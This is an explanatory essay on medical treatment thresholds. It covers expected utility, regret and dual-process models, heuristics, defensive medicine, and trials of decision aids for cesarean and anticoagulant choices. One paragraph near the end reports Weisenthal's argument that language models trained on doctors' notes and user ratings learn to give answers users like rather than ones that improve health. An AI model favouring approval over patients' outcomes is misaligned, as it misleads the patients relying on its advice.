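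In one of their examples, treating everyone raises average utility by 0.25 and usual care raises it by 0.05, so at most 20 percent (0.05/0.25) of visits can be to doctors who match the simple rule of treating everyone. If the gains are 0.05 and 0.03 instead, the limit is 60 percent. In both cases, the true share could be zero.

The proportion of patients treated can tighten the limit. If doctors in the second example treat 97 percent of patients, at most 25 percent of visits can be to doctors who beat the rule by 0.02. The rule is to treat everyone, so a doctor can differ from it only by withholding treatment. Because utility runs from 0 to 1, gaining or losing 0.02 on average requires leaving at least 2 percent of patients untreated. Only 3 percent go untreated in all, and some of those must account for usual care falling short of the rule.

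A patient can use these figures to decide whether to trust a doctor who advises against the treatment that did best in the trial. In the first example, at most 17 percent of visits are to doctors who beat the rule by 0.05. If the share is that high, the other doctors must do 0.25 worse than the rule on average. Following the advice therefore gains 0.05 if the doctor is one who beats the rule, and loses an average of 0.25 otherwise. The patient should follow it only if the chance that the doctor beats the rule is above 0.25/(0.25 + 0.05), or 83 percent. This is the treatment threshold formula, applied to doctors instead of drugs. Raising the chance from 17 to 83 percent would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of 25, which a degree from a famous medical school is unlikely to provide.

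Assuming that no doctor does worse than treating nobody makes the limit stricter, because if a few doctors did terrible harm, more of the others could be excellent with the same overall average. The method also assumes that doctors who treat more readily see the same kinds of patients as those who treat less, and that the utilities include everything patients care about. In Shahn and Stensrud's example of heart valve replacement, inserting the valve through a blood vessel gave better short-term results in trials than open surgery, but surgeons often prefer open surgery for younger patients because a surgical valve may last longer. That choice would look like a mistake if outcomes were compared only over the first year.

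Applying the test to atrial fibrillation would be difficult. It requires an accurate count of the strokes that patients had under usual care, but when Abaluck and colleagues checked records at one veterans' hospital, 40 percent of the patients coded as having a current stroke had only had one in the past. The test also requires the average effects of treating all of the veterans and of treating none of them. Estimating these from the trials requires adjusting for the veterans' higher bleeding risk, which again depends on how harm rises with risk.

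With enough patients per doctor, researchers could estimate each doctor's results separately instead of setting a limit for the whole group. Those estimates still would not show whether to trust a doctor who nearly always follows the trial but is convinced that a particular patient is an exception. Shahn and Stensrud point out that once a trial has persuaded most doctors to treat almost everyone, the patients they still leave untreated are probably the ones they feel surest about. Usual care from before the trial is then a poor guide to how often doctors are right to leave such patients untreated.

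## Are departures from the model mistakes?

Doctors also depart from the calculation when they have no special knowledge of the patient. A doctor may fear one kind of error more than another, go by instinct, use a rule of thumb or want to avoid a lawsuit. Researchers have built theories of choice around several of these tendencies. Some argue that a decision can be rational under one of these theories even when another option has higher expected utility.

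### Regret

In 1985 the physician Alvan Feinstein used the term "chagrin factor" for doctors' wish to avoid choices they would later regret. Regret has since become the main alternative to expected utility in research on treatment thresholds. Scarffe, Coates and colleagues (2024), in *Decision threshold models in medical decision making*, found 95 articles on thresholds that go beyond expected utility. Of the 68 that named a theory, 24 used regret, more than any other theory.

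Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues (2010), in *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis*, define regret as the utility of the choice that would have been best in hindsight, minus the utility of the choice the doctor made. They measure *anticipated regret*, the regret a person expects to feel if a choice turns out to be wrong, by asking the doctor for two ratings from 0 to 100. $B_1$ is the regret at having withheld a treatment the patient needed, and $H_1$ is the regret at having given one the patient didn't need. The doctor's threshold is then

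$$p_{\text{regret}} = \frac{1}{1+B_1/H_1}$$

A doctor who answers 60 and 30 thinks withholding a needed treatment is twice as bad as giving a needless one, and should treat if the chance of disease is above 33 percent. In an example about prostate biopsies, one imaginary physician answers 50 and 10, which gives a threshold of 17 percent, and another answers 70 and 60, which gives a threshold of 46 percent. If a man has a 20 percent chance of cancer, only the first physician would do a biopsy.

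The formula has the same form as Pauker and Kassirer's. If regret is the utility lost by choosing wrongly, the expected regret is $(1-p)H$ for treating and $pB$ for withholding treatment. Treating has the smaller expected regret when $pB$ is greater than $(1-p)H$, which is also when it has the higher expected utility.

This holds for any number of options. An option's expected regret is what a doctor with perfect foresight would achieve on average, minus the option's own expected utility. Perfect foresight would achieve the same whichever option the doctor is considering, so the option with the least expected regret always has the highest expected utility. Tsalatsanis and colleagues derive the formulas of decision curve analysis from regret and get exactly the same ones. (Minimax regret is a different rule, because it ignores the probabilities.)

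A doctor who minimizes expected regret departs from the published calculation only by entering different values, which can be reasonable. *Dual processing model of medical decision-making* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2012) quotes an argument by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and others that a theory that ignores regret may not maximize utility as people actually experience it. If a patient would be tormented by having refused an operation, that torment is part of the outcome, and the patient's utility should include it. The argument for including the doctor's regret is much weaker, because the calculation is supposed to find what is best for the patient.

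### When large regrets count for more

Regret leads to different choices if it grows faster than the loss. Suppose a loss twice as large feels four times as bad. For a treatment with a benefit of 9 and a harm of 1, the two regrets are 81 and 1, and the threshold for treating falls from 10 percent to 1.2 percent. A doctor who felt this way would treat more readily whenever the benefit is larger than the harm. This kind of regret therefore can't explain why doctors in the tuberculosis studies named thresholds far above the calculated ones.

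It can also make a person's choices go round in a circle. Suppose that a disease has three equally likely forms, which no test can tell apart, and that three treatments add different numbers of years to the patient's life:

| | Form 1 | Form 2 | Form 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
| Treatment B | 2 years | 3 years | 1 year |
| Treatment C | 3 years | 1 year | 2 years |

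Each treatment adds two years on average. Suppose a patient's regret is the square of the years lost. If only A and B are available, choosing A loses one year in form 1 and one year in form 2, for a total regret of 2. Choosing B loses two years in form 3, for a regret of 4, so the patient chooses A. By the same arithmetic, the patient prefers B to C and C to A.

These preferences violate transitivity, one of the conditions behind expected utility theory and the hardest to give up. A doctor who described the treatments two at a time could lead the patient to any of the three by changing the order. This is a good reason to think regret of this kind is a poor guide, even for a patient who feels it.

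### Errors a doctor can live with

Some researchers propose that a doctor needs only to keep regret tolerable. *Acceptable regret* is the utility a person is willing to lose if a decision turns out to be wrong. If a doctor could bear to lose a fraction $r_b$ of the treatment's benefit $B$, withholding treatment is tolerable when the expected loss $pB$ is at most $r_bB$, so the chance of disease $p$ must be at most $r_b$. If the doctor could bear a fraction $r_h$ of the treatment's harm, treating is tolerable when the chance of disease is at least $1-r_h$.

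Tsalatsanis and colleagues find these fractions by asking about groups of patients. Their first imaginary physician could tolerate missing one of 20 men with cancer, so $r_b$ is 5 percent. The second could tolerate biopsying 40 of 80 healthy men, so $r_h$ is 50 percent.

Unlike minimizing expected regret, this rule can conflict with expected utility even when the values are the same, because the doctor considers only one error at a time. If the benefit is 9 and the harm is 1, the treatment threshold is 10 percent. A doctor whose $r_b$ is 15 percent will be comfortable withholding treatment from a patient with a 12 percent chance of disease. Treating that patient would gain 0.2 on average (0.12 × 9 − 0.88 × 1), so withholding treatment is worse, but the loss is small compared with the gain of 9 from treating a patient who certainly has the disease.

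Acceptable regret may also explain why doctors order tests that can't change the treatment. Suppose a doctor can tolerate withholding treatment only when the chance of disease is below 5 percent, and giving it only when the chance is above 95 percent. For every patient in between, the doctor can't tolerate either decision and so keeps testing. Djulbegovic and colleagues therefore argue that the "stubborn quest for diagnostic certainty" may not be irrational. This explains why the doctor wants the test, but if no result would change the treatment, the patient has the needle or the scan mainly for the doctor's peace of mind.

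The idea is more persuasive when the regret is the patient's. Djulbegovic and colleagues report that patients near the end of life would accept a possibly mistaken hospice referral only if their chance of dying within six months was above 96 percent. They suggest that this may be why patients typically enter a hospice less than a week before they die. A patient who understands what a hospice offers and still wants to be nearly certain of the prognosis before entering one is making a judgment about their own life, and a doctor has no better values to substitute for the patient's.

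### Mixing intuition with calculation

Many psychologists distinguish fast, automatic, emotional thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. Dual-process theories explain behavior by a combination of the two. Djulbegovic and colleagues (2012) applied one such theory to the treatment threshold. In their model, deliberate thinking weights each outcome by its probability, as in expected utility theory. Intuition registers only whether an outcome is possible, so it gives "the patient has the disease" and "the patient doesn't" a weight of one half each.

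Let $B_2$ and $H_2$ be the measured benefit and harm, $B_1$ and $H_1$ the benefit and harm as the doctor feels them, and $\gamma$ the weight of intuition, from 0 to 1. The doctor treats if

$$(1-\gamma)\left[pB_2-(1-p)H_2\right]+\frac{\gamma}{2}(B_1-H_1)>0$$

Setting the left side to zero and solving for $p$ gives the dual-process threshold:

$$T = T_{EU}\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{2(1-\gamma)}\cdot\frac{H_1}{H_2}\left(1-\frac{B_1}{H_1}\right)\right]$$

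Here $T_{EU}$ is the ordinary threshold, $H_2/(H_2+B_2)$. Suppose it is 10 percent, intuition and calculation have equal weight ($\gamma$ = 0.5), and the harm feels to the doctor twice as large as researchers measured ($H_1/H_2$ = 2) and twice as large as the benefit feels ($B_1/H_1$ = 0.5). The threshold is then 10% × (1 + 0.5 × 2 × 0.5) = 15 percent. If intuition has no weight, the threshold stays at 10 percent.

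Small changes in $\gamma$ can change the threshold greatly. Djulbegovic and colleagues give the example of a possible blood clot in the lung in a patient at high risk of bleeding, for whom the ordinary threshold is 22 percent. The doctor, perhaps because the last such patient bled badly, feels that the harm of anticoagulants exceeds their benefit by 10 percentage points. The threshold is then 44 percent if $\gamma$ is 0.5 and 97 percent if it is 0.77. At 0.78 the threshold passes 100 percent, so the doctor never treats. Djulbegovic and colleagues say the formula is only a rough description of how doctors think.

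They chose 0.77 to match experts who recommend anticoagulants only when a clot is more than 95 percent likely. But those experts may have expected doctors to order more tests before deciding. In the 2014 vignettes, when further tests were not available, nearly all participants treated a patient with a 50 percent chance of a clot unless the balance of benefit and harm was poor.

Strangely, the dual-process model also implies that a doctor who is less impressed by a treatment than the evidence warrants can end up treating everyone. Suppose the measured benefit is nine times the harm, but the doctor feels that it is only five times the harm, and feels the harm to be as large as researchers measured. Putting these feelings into the ordinary formula would raise the threshold from 10 to 17 percent. In the dual-process model with $\gamma$ at 0.5, the threshold instead falls below zero. In this model,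 intuition ignores probability, so it favors treating whenever the felt benefit is larger than the felt harm, however unlikely the disease.

Djulbegovic and colleagues cite experiments in which people in emotional situations responded to whether something could happen but not to how likely it was. The model may therefore describe how frightened doctors think, but it is hard to defend as advice, because a patient with a 1 percent chance of disease and one with a 60 percent chance need different care.

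It is also unclear whether only intuition responds to regret, as the model assumes. *Thinking Styles and Regret in Physicians* cites a study by Colombo and colleagues which suggests that intuitive people may feel less regret than analytical ones. Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues (2015) extended the model to diagnostic tests and found that a doctor guided by intuition alone would never order one, since a test only changes probabilities. That finding fits poorly with the idea that doctors' feelings lead them to test too much.

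### Does the mixed model fit better because it is more flexible?

In the 2014 study, the dual-process model agreed with more of the participants' decisions than either expected utility or regret did. A model with an adjustable weight can often fit better because researchers can choose the weight that works. Djulbegovic and colleagues instead calculated the weight, $\gamma$, from each participant's regret ratings. They divided the distance between the regret threshold and the ordinary threshold by the ordinary threshold, and capped the result at 1.

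But this way of calculating $\gamma$ causes other problems. If the ordinary threshold is 10 percent, $\gamma$ is 1 whenever the regret threshold is at least 20 percent. The doctor in the first example, whose felt benefit is half the felt harm, has a regret threshold of 67 percent, so $\gamma$ would be 1 instead of 0.5 and the formula would divide by zero. The model then reduces to treating if the felt benefit is larger than the felt harm, whatever the chance of disease. The formula also divides a rating of regret by a measured harm, such as deaths per 100 patients, so its result depends on how one converts between the two scales.

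The model did better in some vignettes than in others:

| Decisions that agreed with each model | Possible lung clot | Leukemia |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 97 of 123 | 71 of 123 |
| Regret | 106 of 123 | 81 of 123 |
| Dual-process | 100 of 123 | 108 of 123 |

The dual-process model's advantage over regret comes entirely from the leukemia vignettes. Djulbegovic and colleagues think this is because an unfamiliar disease makes doctors deliberate as well as follow their instincts. But those vignettes did not state the chance of relapse, so it is hard to know what probability the participants had in mind.

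The vignettes about clots always stated the probability as 50 percent. At that probability, the regret model also predicts treatment whenever the felt benefit is at least as large as the felt harm, so these vignettes can't show whether doctors take probability into account.

One of the dual-process figures is also hard to reproduce. In the clot vignette with the best treatment, all 41 participants treated, and the regret model predicted this for 37 of them. Those 37 must have felt that the benefit was at least as large as the harm, so their dual-process threshold can't be higher than their ordinary one. The dual-process model should therefore have predicted treatment for at least the same 37, but the published number is 30. Perhaps the researchers counted a prediction as a failure when the participant's $\gamma$ was 1, which leaves the formula undefined. If so, the table understates how well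 the dual-process model did with clots.

The study is decent evidence that doctors' feelings about errors help predict what they do, but weak evidence for this particular formula. It provides little evidence on whether doctors *should* decide this way.

### After a bad outcome

A doctor's feelings can change without any change in the next patient's prospects. The economist Manasvini Singh studied more than 86,000 deliveries over 21 years at two academic hospitals. In an article for The Conversation, *People use mental shortcuts to make difficult decisions*, Singh reports that after a complication, physicians were more likely to switch to the other method of delivery for their next patient. If a woman hemorrhaged during a vaginal delivery, the physician's next patient was more likely to have a cesarean, even if nothing about her own case called for one. Patient Safety Solutions describes this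 pattern as "win-stay/lose-shift", which means repeating what worked last time and changing what didn't.

A single complication should have almost no effect on a physician's estimate of the risk. If 50 of a physician's last 1,000 vaginal deliveries led to a hemorrhage, one more raises the rate from 5.0 to 5.1 percent. Physicians also switched from cesareans to vaginal deliveries, so a general preference for surgery can't explain the pattern. Some switches may have had good reasons that weren't in the records, but it is hard to see why such reasons would follow a complication in a different patient. The effects on patients' health were small, according to AAAS's press release about the study, *If doctors use heuristics to guide delivery decisions*.

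Choudhry and colleagues found in *Impact of adverse events on prescribing warfarin in patients with atrial fibrillation* (2006) that doctors prescribed warfarin less often after one of their patients bled while taking it, but not more often after a patient who was not taking it had a stroke. Doctors may feel more responsible for a bleed they caused than for a stroke they could have prevented. It is also easier to blame a particular bleed on the drug than to know that the drug would have prevented a particular stroke.

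A patient's death can also make doctors treat later patients sooner. Djulbegovic and colleagues describe a randomized trial by Hemmerich and colleagues on small aneurysms of the abdominal aorta, which are bulges in the body's main artery. Guidelines advise doctors to monitor these instead of operating. Physicians who had a patient die during this watchful waiting chose surgery sooner for later patients, even when this went against the guidelines.

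Djulbegovic and colleagues cite this trial in support of the dual-process model, which they say predicts that a recent emotional experience will raise the doctor's threshold. But a physician who operates sooner has lowered the threshold for surgery. The model fits both results, because a death during waiting increases the felt benefit of surgery and a bleed on warfarin increases the felt harm of the drug. But it can't predict which way a doctor's threshold will move unless we already know which error the doctor regrets.

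These departures are the clearest mistakes. The last patient's bad luck has almost no effect on the next patient's risks and none on what that patient wants. A doctor who has just lost a patient could reasonably ask a colleague to check the next decision.

### Good enough decisions

Doctors rarely have time for the full calculation. Djulbegovic and colleagues put a typical consultation at about 11 minutes, with less than two available for looking up evidence. The economist Herbert Simon's idea of *bounded rationality* is that decisions should be judged in light of the limits on people's time, memory and knowledge. Simon thought that people sensibly look for a good enough option instead of the best possible one, and he called this satisficing.

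A doctor can decide with a *fast-and-frugal tree*, a short series of yes-or-no questions in which every answer either settles the decision or leads to the next question. Green and Mehr published a well-known tree in 1997 for deciding whether a patient who may be having a heart attack should go to a coronary care unit or an ordinary bed. The doctor first checks the ECG for a certain change and sends the patient to the unit if it is present. If it is absent, the doctor asks whether chest pain is the main complaint, and sends the patient to an ordinary bed if it isn't. The remaining patients go to the unit if they have any one of a few other warning signs, such as a previous heart attack, and to an ordinary bed if they have none.

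The next table shows how such a tree might sort 1,000 patients. The numbers are invented.

| Answer that settles the decision | Patients | Having a heart attack | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECG change | 100 | 40 (40%) | Coronary care unit |
| No ECG change, chest pain not the main complaint | 500 | 5 (1%) | Ordinary bed |
| Chest pain and another warning sign | 150 | 15 (10%) | Coronary care unit |
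| Chest pain but no other sign | 250 | 5 (2%) | Ordinary bed |

The doctor using the tree does no multiplication, but if these are the only facts available, she makes the same decisions as a doctor who calculates each patient's risk and uses any threshold between 2 and 10 percent. If the right threshold were 1.5 percent, the last group should go to the unit too, and the tree would have to be redesigned. The tree is therefore more a simpler way of getting nearly the same result as expected utility than a rival to it, and the threshold can be used to check whether the tree's exits are in the right places.

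Simple rules can even beat complicated ones. Djulbegovic and Elqayam report that a tree for chest pain outperformed a statistical model with 50 variables. A complicated model requires estimating many numbers from limited data, and some of those estimates will reflect chance patterns in that data. The advantage of simple rules shrinks as the data grow. In Mullainathan and Obermeyer's much larger study, the facts that doctors ignored helped predict blockages, and doctors who relied too heavily on chest pain missed patients with less typical symptoms. The tree in the table would send those patients to ordinary beds unless their ECGs had changed.

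So using a shortcut isn't a mistake in itself. It becomes one if a better method would take little extra effort, for instance because a hospital's computer can calculate the risk before the doctor enters the room.

### Protecting the doctor

Some departures are good for the doctor and bad for the patient. *Defensive medicine* is care that a doctor gives, or avoids, mainly to reduce the risk of a lawsuit or complaint. Suppose again that the benefit is 9 and the harm is 1, but that a doctor who misses the disease also fears a lawsuit, which the doctor counts as a further loss of 10. The doctor's own threshold is then

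$$\frac{H}{H+B+10}=\frac{1}{1+9+10}=5\%$$

A patient with a 7 percent chance of disease gets the treatment, although on average it makes that patient worse off by 0.93 × 1 − 0.07 × 9 = 0.3. If the doctor instead feared a lawsuit over side effects, the threshold for treating would be 11/20, or 55 percent, and many patients would go without a treatment they needed.

Djulbegovic and colleagues discuss such motives under the argumentative theory of reasoning, the idea that people reason mainly to justify themselves to others. On this view, a doctor picks the decision that is easiest to defend. Djulbegovic and colleagues say that when a conflict of interest, such as the wish to avoid a lawsuit, influences doctors' decisions, the behavior may be "quite rational", though not necessarily moral. This seems right, so teaching doctors about probability would do little to stop defensive medicine. A doctor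 who has correctly calculated the risk of a lawsuit has made no error of reasoning. Changing the behavior would require lowering that risk, for example by protecting doctors who follow sound guidelines.

The doctor's own regret has the same effect on the patient. If the extra loss of 10 came from the doctor's dread of missing a diagnosis rather than from a lawsuit, the threshold would still be 5 percent and the patient would still lose 0.3. Regret is a more sympathetic motive because it usually comes from caring about patients. But Tsalatsanis and colleagues assume that the treating physician feels the regret, so their method puts the physician's feelings where the original formula has the patient's utilities. The two may agree, since a doctor who knows a patient well may regret exactly what the patient would. If they don't, the doctor has no right to decide based on his or her own feelings.

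### Different theories for different situations

Djulbegovic and Elqayam conclude from this variety that no single theory of rationality suits all of medicine. They think expected utility may be best for policy, where officials have time and computers and are not treating a particular patient. They suggest that a simple rule or acceptable regret may work better at the bedside, and they favor intuition in a life-threatening emergency. Djulbegovic and colleagues call this view "normative pluralism".

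Much of the case for departing from the model is sensible as advice about *methods*. A doctor whose patient has stopped breathing should not draw a decision tree. Expected utility theory implies this too, because the delay would harm the patient more than a better-calculated decision could help. The theory defines which option is best, but people don't have to find that option by arithmetic.

The case for different *standards* is weaker. Djulbegovic and Elqayam say that expected utility theory can't take context or individual differences into account. Their example is screening for bowel cancer, which American policy at the time recommended from age 50 to 75. They propose a simple bedside rule that doctors should still offer a colonoscopy to a patient over 75 who is fit and has no other illness. The rule is good because a fit patient of 78 may live long enough to benefit. But a calculation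 that used this patient's life expectancy instead of the average would lead to the same advice. The example is an objection to applying averages to everyone, which expected utility theory doesn't require.

The most serious objection to pluralism is that it can excuse almost any choice. If a patient has a 5 percent chance of tuberculosis, a doctor who treats can appeal to expected utility, since the calculated threshold was about 3 percent, while one who doesn't can appeal to regret. If both are rational, calling a choice rational no longer helps anyone decide what to do, and an insurer or hospital could never show that care was overused or underused.

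Djulbegovic and colleagues anticipate this charge and reply that their relativism is moderate. They don't accept that "anything goes", because the theory has to match the situation. For this to work, someone must say in advance which theory applies to which situation. Otherwise, doctors can pick whichever theory supports what they have already done. Djulbegovic and Elqayam admit that researchers still need to find out which theory suits which situation.

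To compare how patients fare when doctors use simple rules, intuition or full calculations, researchers would need a common measure of success. Djulbegovic and Elqayam supply one by defining rationality as acting in a way that achieves one's goals, which in medicine usually means better health. But comparing patients' average results, measured by what those patients value, is very close to comparing expected utilities. Pluralism about methods therefore seems to depend on something like the single standard that pluralists reject. A critic who shares Buchak's view of risk could still dispute how to average the results, but that objection concerns the patient's attitude to risk and gives no reason to count the doctor's regret.

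One of the two imaginary physicians with different regrets would biopsy a man with a 20 percent chance of prostate cancer, and the other would not. Both decisions are rational under regret theory, even though the man's condition and wishes are the same in each case. If he minds a biopsy much less than a missed cancer, the physician who decided against the biopsy made the wrong decision for him, and could have avoided the mistake by asking what he preferred.

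## Does calculating expected outcomes improve care?

A method can be right in theory and still fail in a clinic, where patients are frightened and doctors are short of time. Researchers have therefore run trials in which some patients or doctors get help with a decision and others don't. The help can succeed by bringing choices closer to what a model or guideline recommends, by making patients surer of their choices, or by improving their health. It can do one of these without the others, as when a patient confidently follows a wrong guideline and gets worse care.

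Researchers often use the Decisional Conflict Scale, a 16-item questionnaire, to measure how sure people feel about a choice. In *Patient-Selection of a Clinical Trial Primary Outcome*, 77 of 100 patients with atrial fibrillation thought this scale reflected their experience of deciding about anticoagulants better than a scale of regret did. But neither scale measures whether patients had fewer strokes.

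### Birth after a cesarean

A woman who has had one cesarean can plan another or try for a vaginal birth. Trying for a vaginal birth may tear the scar in her womb or end in an emergency cesarean, but a planned cesarean can also cause complications. Montgomery, Emmett and colleagues (2007) tested whether decision analysis helps with this choice in *Two decision aids for mode of delivery among women with previous caesarean*. Their trial, DiAMOND, included 742 pregnant women at four maternity units in England and Scotland.

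The researchers randomly assigned the women to three groups. One received only usual care. Another also used a laptop program that described the possible outcomes for mother and baby and gave their probabilities. *The DiAMOND trial protocol* (Montgomery, 2004) explains the third group's program, which calculated expected utility. Each woman in this group read descriptions of the outcomes and rated each one by marking a point on a line. The program combined her ratings with probabilities in a decision tree that she could not see, and printed the option with the higher expected utility.

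Suppose a woman rates a vaginal birth at 0.95, a planned cesarean at 0.80 and an emergency cesarean at 0.50, and a quarter of attempts at vaginal birth end in an emergency cesarean. (These numbers are invented, and the real tree had more outcomes.) Trying for a vaginal birth then has an expected utility of 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.84, which is higher than 0.80, so the program recommends it. If she rated an emergency cesarean at 0.30, the expected utility would fall to 0.79, and the program would recommend a planned cesarean.

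| | Usual care | Information | Decision analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program showed probabilities | – | Yes | No |
| Program recommended an option | – | No | Yes |
| Decisional conflict, compared with usual care | – | −6.2 | −4.0 |
| Vaginal births | 30% | 29% | 37% |

*(Decisional conflict is on a scale of 100 points)*

Both programs made women surer of their decision, but the calculation doesn't seem to be the reason, because the program without it did at least as well. The effects were modest. Montgomery had suggested that a difference of about 5 to 7.5 points separates people who make a decision from those who put it off, and only the information program reached that range. Pooled results in *The effectiveness of decision aids for pregnancy related decision-making in women* show an even smaller average effect, 2.4 points, for women who have had a cesarean. According to the University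 of Bristol's *Reducing caesarean rates*, both programs also reduced anxiety and improved knowledge, and women in the decision analysis group were more satisfied.

Decision analysis might substantially affect national cesarean rates, as Montgomery and colleagues concluded, but the evidence is weak. The confidence interval for the comparison with usual care runs from about 1 percentage point fewer vaginal births to 18 points more. The researchers planned a trial large enough to detect a doubling of the odds of vaginal birth, but the estimated increase was 42 percent.

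Even if the increase in vaginal births were certain, it would not show that the women chose better, because a vaginal birth is not right for every woman and how a woman gives birth depends partly on luck. HEXI's *Making decisions about birth after caesarean*, a University of Oxford page based on interviews with 27 women from the trial, reports that four who wanted a vaginal birth had an emergency cesarean instead. Montgomery's seven planned outcomes did not include the health of mother and baby or whether women followed the program's recommendation.

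### Warfarin or aspirin

The DARTS II trial came closer to testing expected utility theory as its founders stated it. Patients over 60 with atrial fibrillation had to decide between warfarin and aspirin. Kaner, Heaven and colleagues (2007), in *Medical communication and technology*, describe the three kinds of consultation that the researchers planned:

- *Full decision analysis*: a computer showed the patient's own risks and benefits, the doctor measured the patient's utilities with the standard gamble, and the computer calculated the best treatment.
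- *Short decision aid*: the computer showed the risks and benefits, and doctor and patient discussed them without calculating anything.
- *Paper guidelines*: the doctor advised the patient from guidelines that the researchers had derived from the same decision analysis.

Murtagh, Thomson and colleagues (2007), in *Qualitative methods in a randomised controlled trial*, observed and interviewed 30 participants and found that the standard gamble used in the full version confused them and was unlikely to reveal their real values. The researchers dropped that version in October 2003, according to the trial's public registry entry, ISRCTN's *Decision Analysis in Routine Treatment II* (2002). So the trial can't show whether calculating each patient's expected utility leads to better choices, though it shows that one way of doing so was too hard for these patients.

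*A patient decision aid to support shared decision-making on anti-thrombotic treatment* (Thomson, Eccles and colleagues, 2007) reports the remaining comparison, between the short aid and the guidelines, in 109 patients. Those who used the aid had slightly less decisional conflict right after the consultation. Among patients not already taking warfarin, 4 of 16 started it after using the aid, compared with 15 of 16 who received advice from the guidelines.

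With 69 fewer patients in every 100 taking warfarin, there would be about 2.3 more strokes and 1.3 fewer major bleeds a year, based on the earlier figures (a 5 percent yearly risk of stroke, cut by 68 percent, and 1.9 extra major bleeds per 100 patients). This probably overstates the extra strokes, since aspirin prevents some and the trial excluded people who had already had a stroke. Thomson and colleagues were concerned that the aid reduced the use of an effective treatment.

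But on these figures, a patient who thinks a major bleed is more than 1.8 times as bad as a stroke is right to refuse warfarin. Perhaps the patients who saw their own odds had such values, and following the guidelines, which apply one set of values to everyone, would have overridden them. Or perhaps the way the computer presented the odds put them off warfarin. The trial's results fit either explanation. They could also be due to the doctors rather than the aid, because one family doctor handled all the consultations that used the aid and another handled all the rest, and one may have been more persuasive than the other.

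Other aids have had different effects on treatment. In *Impact of a patient decision aid on care among patients*, the share of patients whose treatment matched American guidelines improved by 12 percentage points more with a decision aid than without one after three months, but this advantage had disappeared by twelve months. Even at three months, the two groups' actual rates did not differ significantly, so the gain depends on the groups' different starting rates. Kunneman, Branda and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of Shared Decision-making for Stroke Prevention in Patients With Atrial Fibrillation*, found that a tool used during appointments improved the conversation but did not significantly change patients' decisions.

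### Guesses and short appointments

In 1977 the physician Alvan Feinstein made two objections to decision analysis: its inputs are guesses, and the work is impractical. The DARTS II trial supports the second. Kaner and colleagues filmed 29 of its consultations. The median length was 21 minutes with the guidelines, 31 with the short aid and 44 with the full analysis, while family doctors usually had about ten. The standard gamble alone took 28 to 51 percent of each full-analysis consultation, and the doctors did not get faster with practice.

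The usual reply is that nobody has to repeat the analysis for every patient. A team can do it once and issue the result as a threshold, a guideline or a fast-and-frugal tree. The paper guidelines in DARTS II, for example, contained the results of the same analysis and took 21 minutes, which was less than half the time but is still too long for most appointments.

This also reduces guesswork, because a team can search the research for probabilities that a busy doctor would have to estimate. But Weisenthal (2025) points out in *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* that a doctor who does a full analysis with the wrong probability of side effects may decide worse than one who does no analysis. For example, the warfarin threshold calculated earlier was a yearly stroke risk of 2.8 percent. A doctor who believed the drug caused three times as many bleeds would calculate a threshold of 8.4 percent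 and withhold it from a typical patient with a risk of 5 percent, which is a worse decision than that of a colleague who prescribed it out of habit.

But a team can't look up what an individual patient wants. Weisenthal's example is the American guideline that recommends statins, which lower cholesterol, to people whose risk of heart disease and stroke is above a fixed level, such as 10 percent. If statins cut this risk by a quarter, and the average person minds the side effects as much as a 2.5 percent chance of a heart attack, the right threshold for that person is 0.025/0.25, or 10 percent. For someone who minds the side effects twice as much, it is 20 percent, so the guideline gives that person the wrong advice if their risk is between 10 and 20 percent.

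One solution is to publish several thresholds: 5 percent for people who mind the side effects half as much as average, 10 percent for the average person and 20 percent for people who mind them twice as much. The doctor then only has to find out roughly how much the patient minds the side effects, which is much easier than using a standard gamble. This would answer most of Feinstein's complaint about time, as long as the decision is common enough for a team to have analyzed it.

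Computers can also work quickly enough for a short appointment, but Weisenthal argues that training a language model to imitate doctors' text does not solve the "treatment problem" of finding the treatment with the highest expected utility for the patient. A model trained on medical notes learns which plan doctors usually write for similar patients. If those doctors prescribe statins by looking only at cholesterol, the model will do the same, because nothing in its training depends on who later had a heart attack. Further training on users' ratings rewards answers that users like, which aren't necessarily the ones that improve patients' health. To learn which treatments work best, the model would need data on what happened to patients and how they felt about it. Getting such data requires either experiments on patients, which ethics restricts, or strong assumptions about why doctors treated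 some patients and not others. Weisenthal is right that imitation alone doesn't guarantee good treatment, but a model that imitates good doctors may still give good advice. Weisenthal also thinks chatbots could help with decision analysis, for example by listing a drug's risks and benefits for doctor and patient to weigh, provided that someone checks the list.

### Prompting the doctor

Another approach is to remind the doctor what the guideline recommends, without considering the patient's values. *Interventions to improve adherence to clinical practice guidelines when treating cardiovascular disease*, a 2025 review, describes a Dutch trial by Arts and colleagues with 39 family doctors and 781 patients with atrial fibrillation. When a patient's treatment departed from the guideline, some doctors saw an on-screen message with a recommendation, others saw a message they could dismiss only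 by recording a reason, and a control group saw no message.

After 11 months, treatment followed the guideline for 55 percent of patients whose doctors had the prompts and 50 percent of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, but the margin of error was about 8 percentage points either way, so the true effect could be anything from a slight worsening to a gain of 13 points.

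*Supporting anticoagulant treatment decision making to optimise stroke prevention in complex patients* reports a similar result for a different way of supporting family doctors. In both groups, 61 percent of patients received the treatment that guidelines considered appropriate, and the doctors were equally unsure of their decisions. In about one case in five, they did not know whether warfarin was the best treatment.

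Both trials measured agreement with a guideline, which is a good measure of care only if the guideline is right. If anticoagulants harm frail patients much more than others, a prompt that made doctors follow a score based on strokes alone could hurt frail patients and still count as a success in the trial.

### A longer list of alternatives

The number of options available can affect what a doctor chooses. In 1995, Redelmeier and the psychologist Eldar Shafir asked doctors about a patient with hip pain whom they were about to refer to a surgeon. When the doctors could also try one drug, 47 percent did so. When they had two drugs to choose from, only 28 percent tried either. This is hard to defend under any theory of consistent choice, because a doctor who would rather try the first drug than only refer the patient has no reason to give up on drugs when a second one is available. Redelmeier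 and Shafir thought that the harder choice made doctors stick with the existing plan.

In *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, Altinger, Maher and colleagues (2025) found the opposite. They gave 402 American physicians an updated version of the hip case and a new one, in which a patient with back pain asks for more oxycodone, an opioid. The alternatives were all nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs), the family that includes ibuprofen. Half the physicians saw one alternative in each case, and the others saw at least two.

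| Chose an alternative | One listed | Two or more listed |
|---|---|---|
| Hip pain | 57.5% | 67.8% |
| Back pain | 30.5% | 56.4% |
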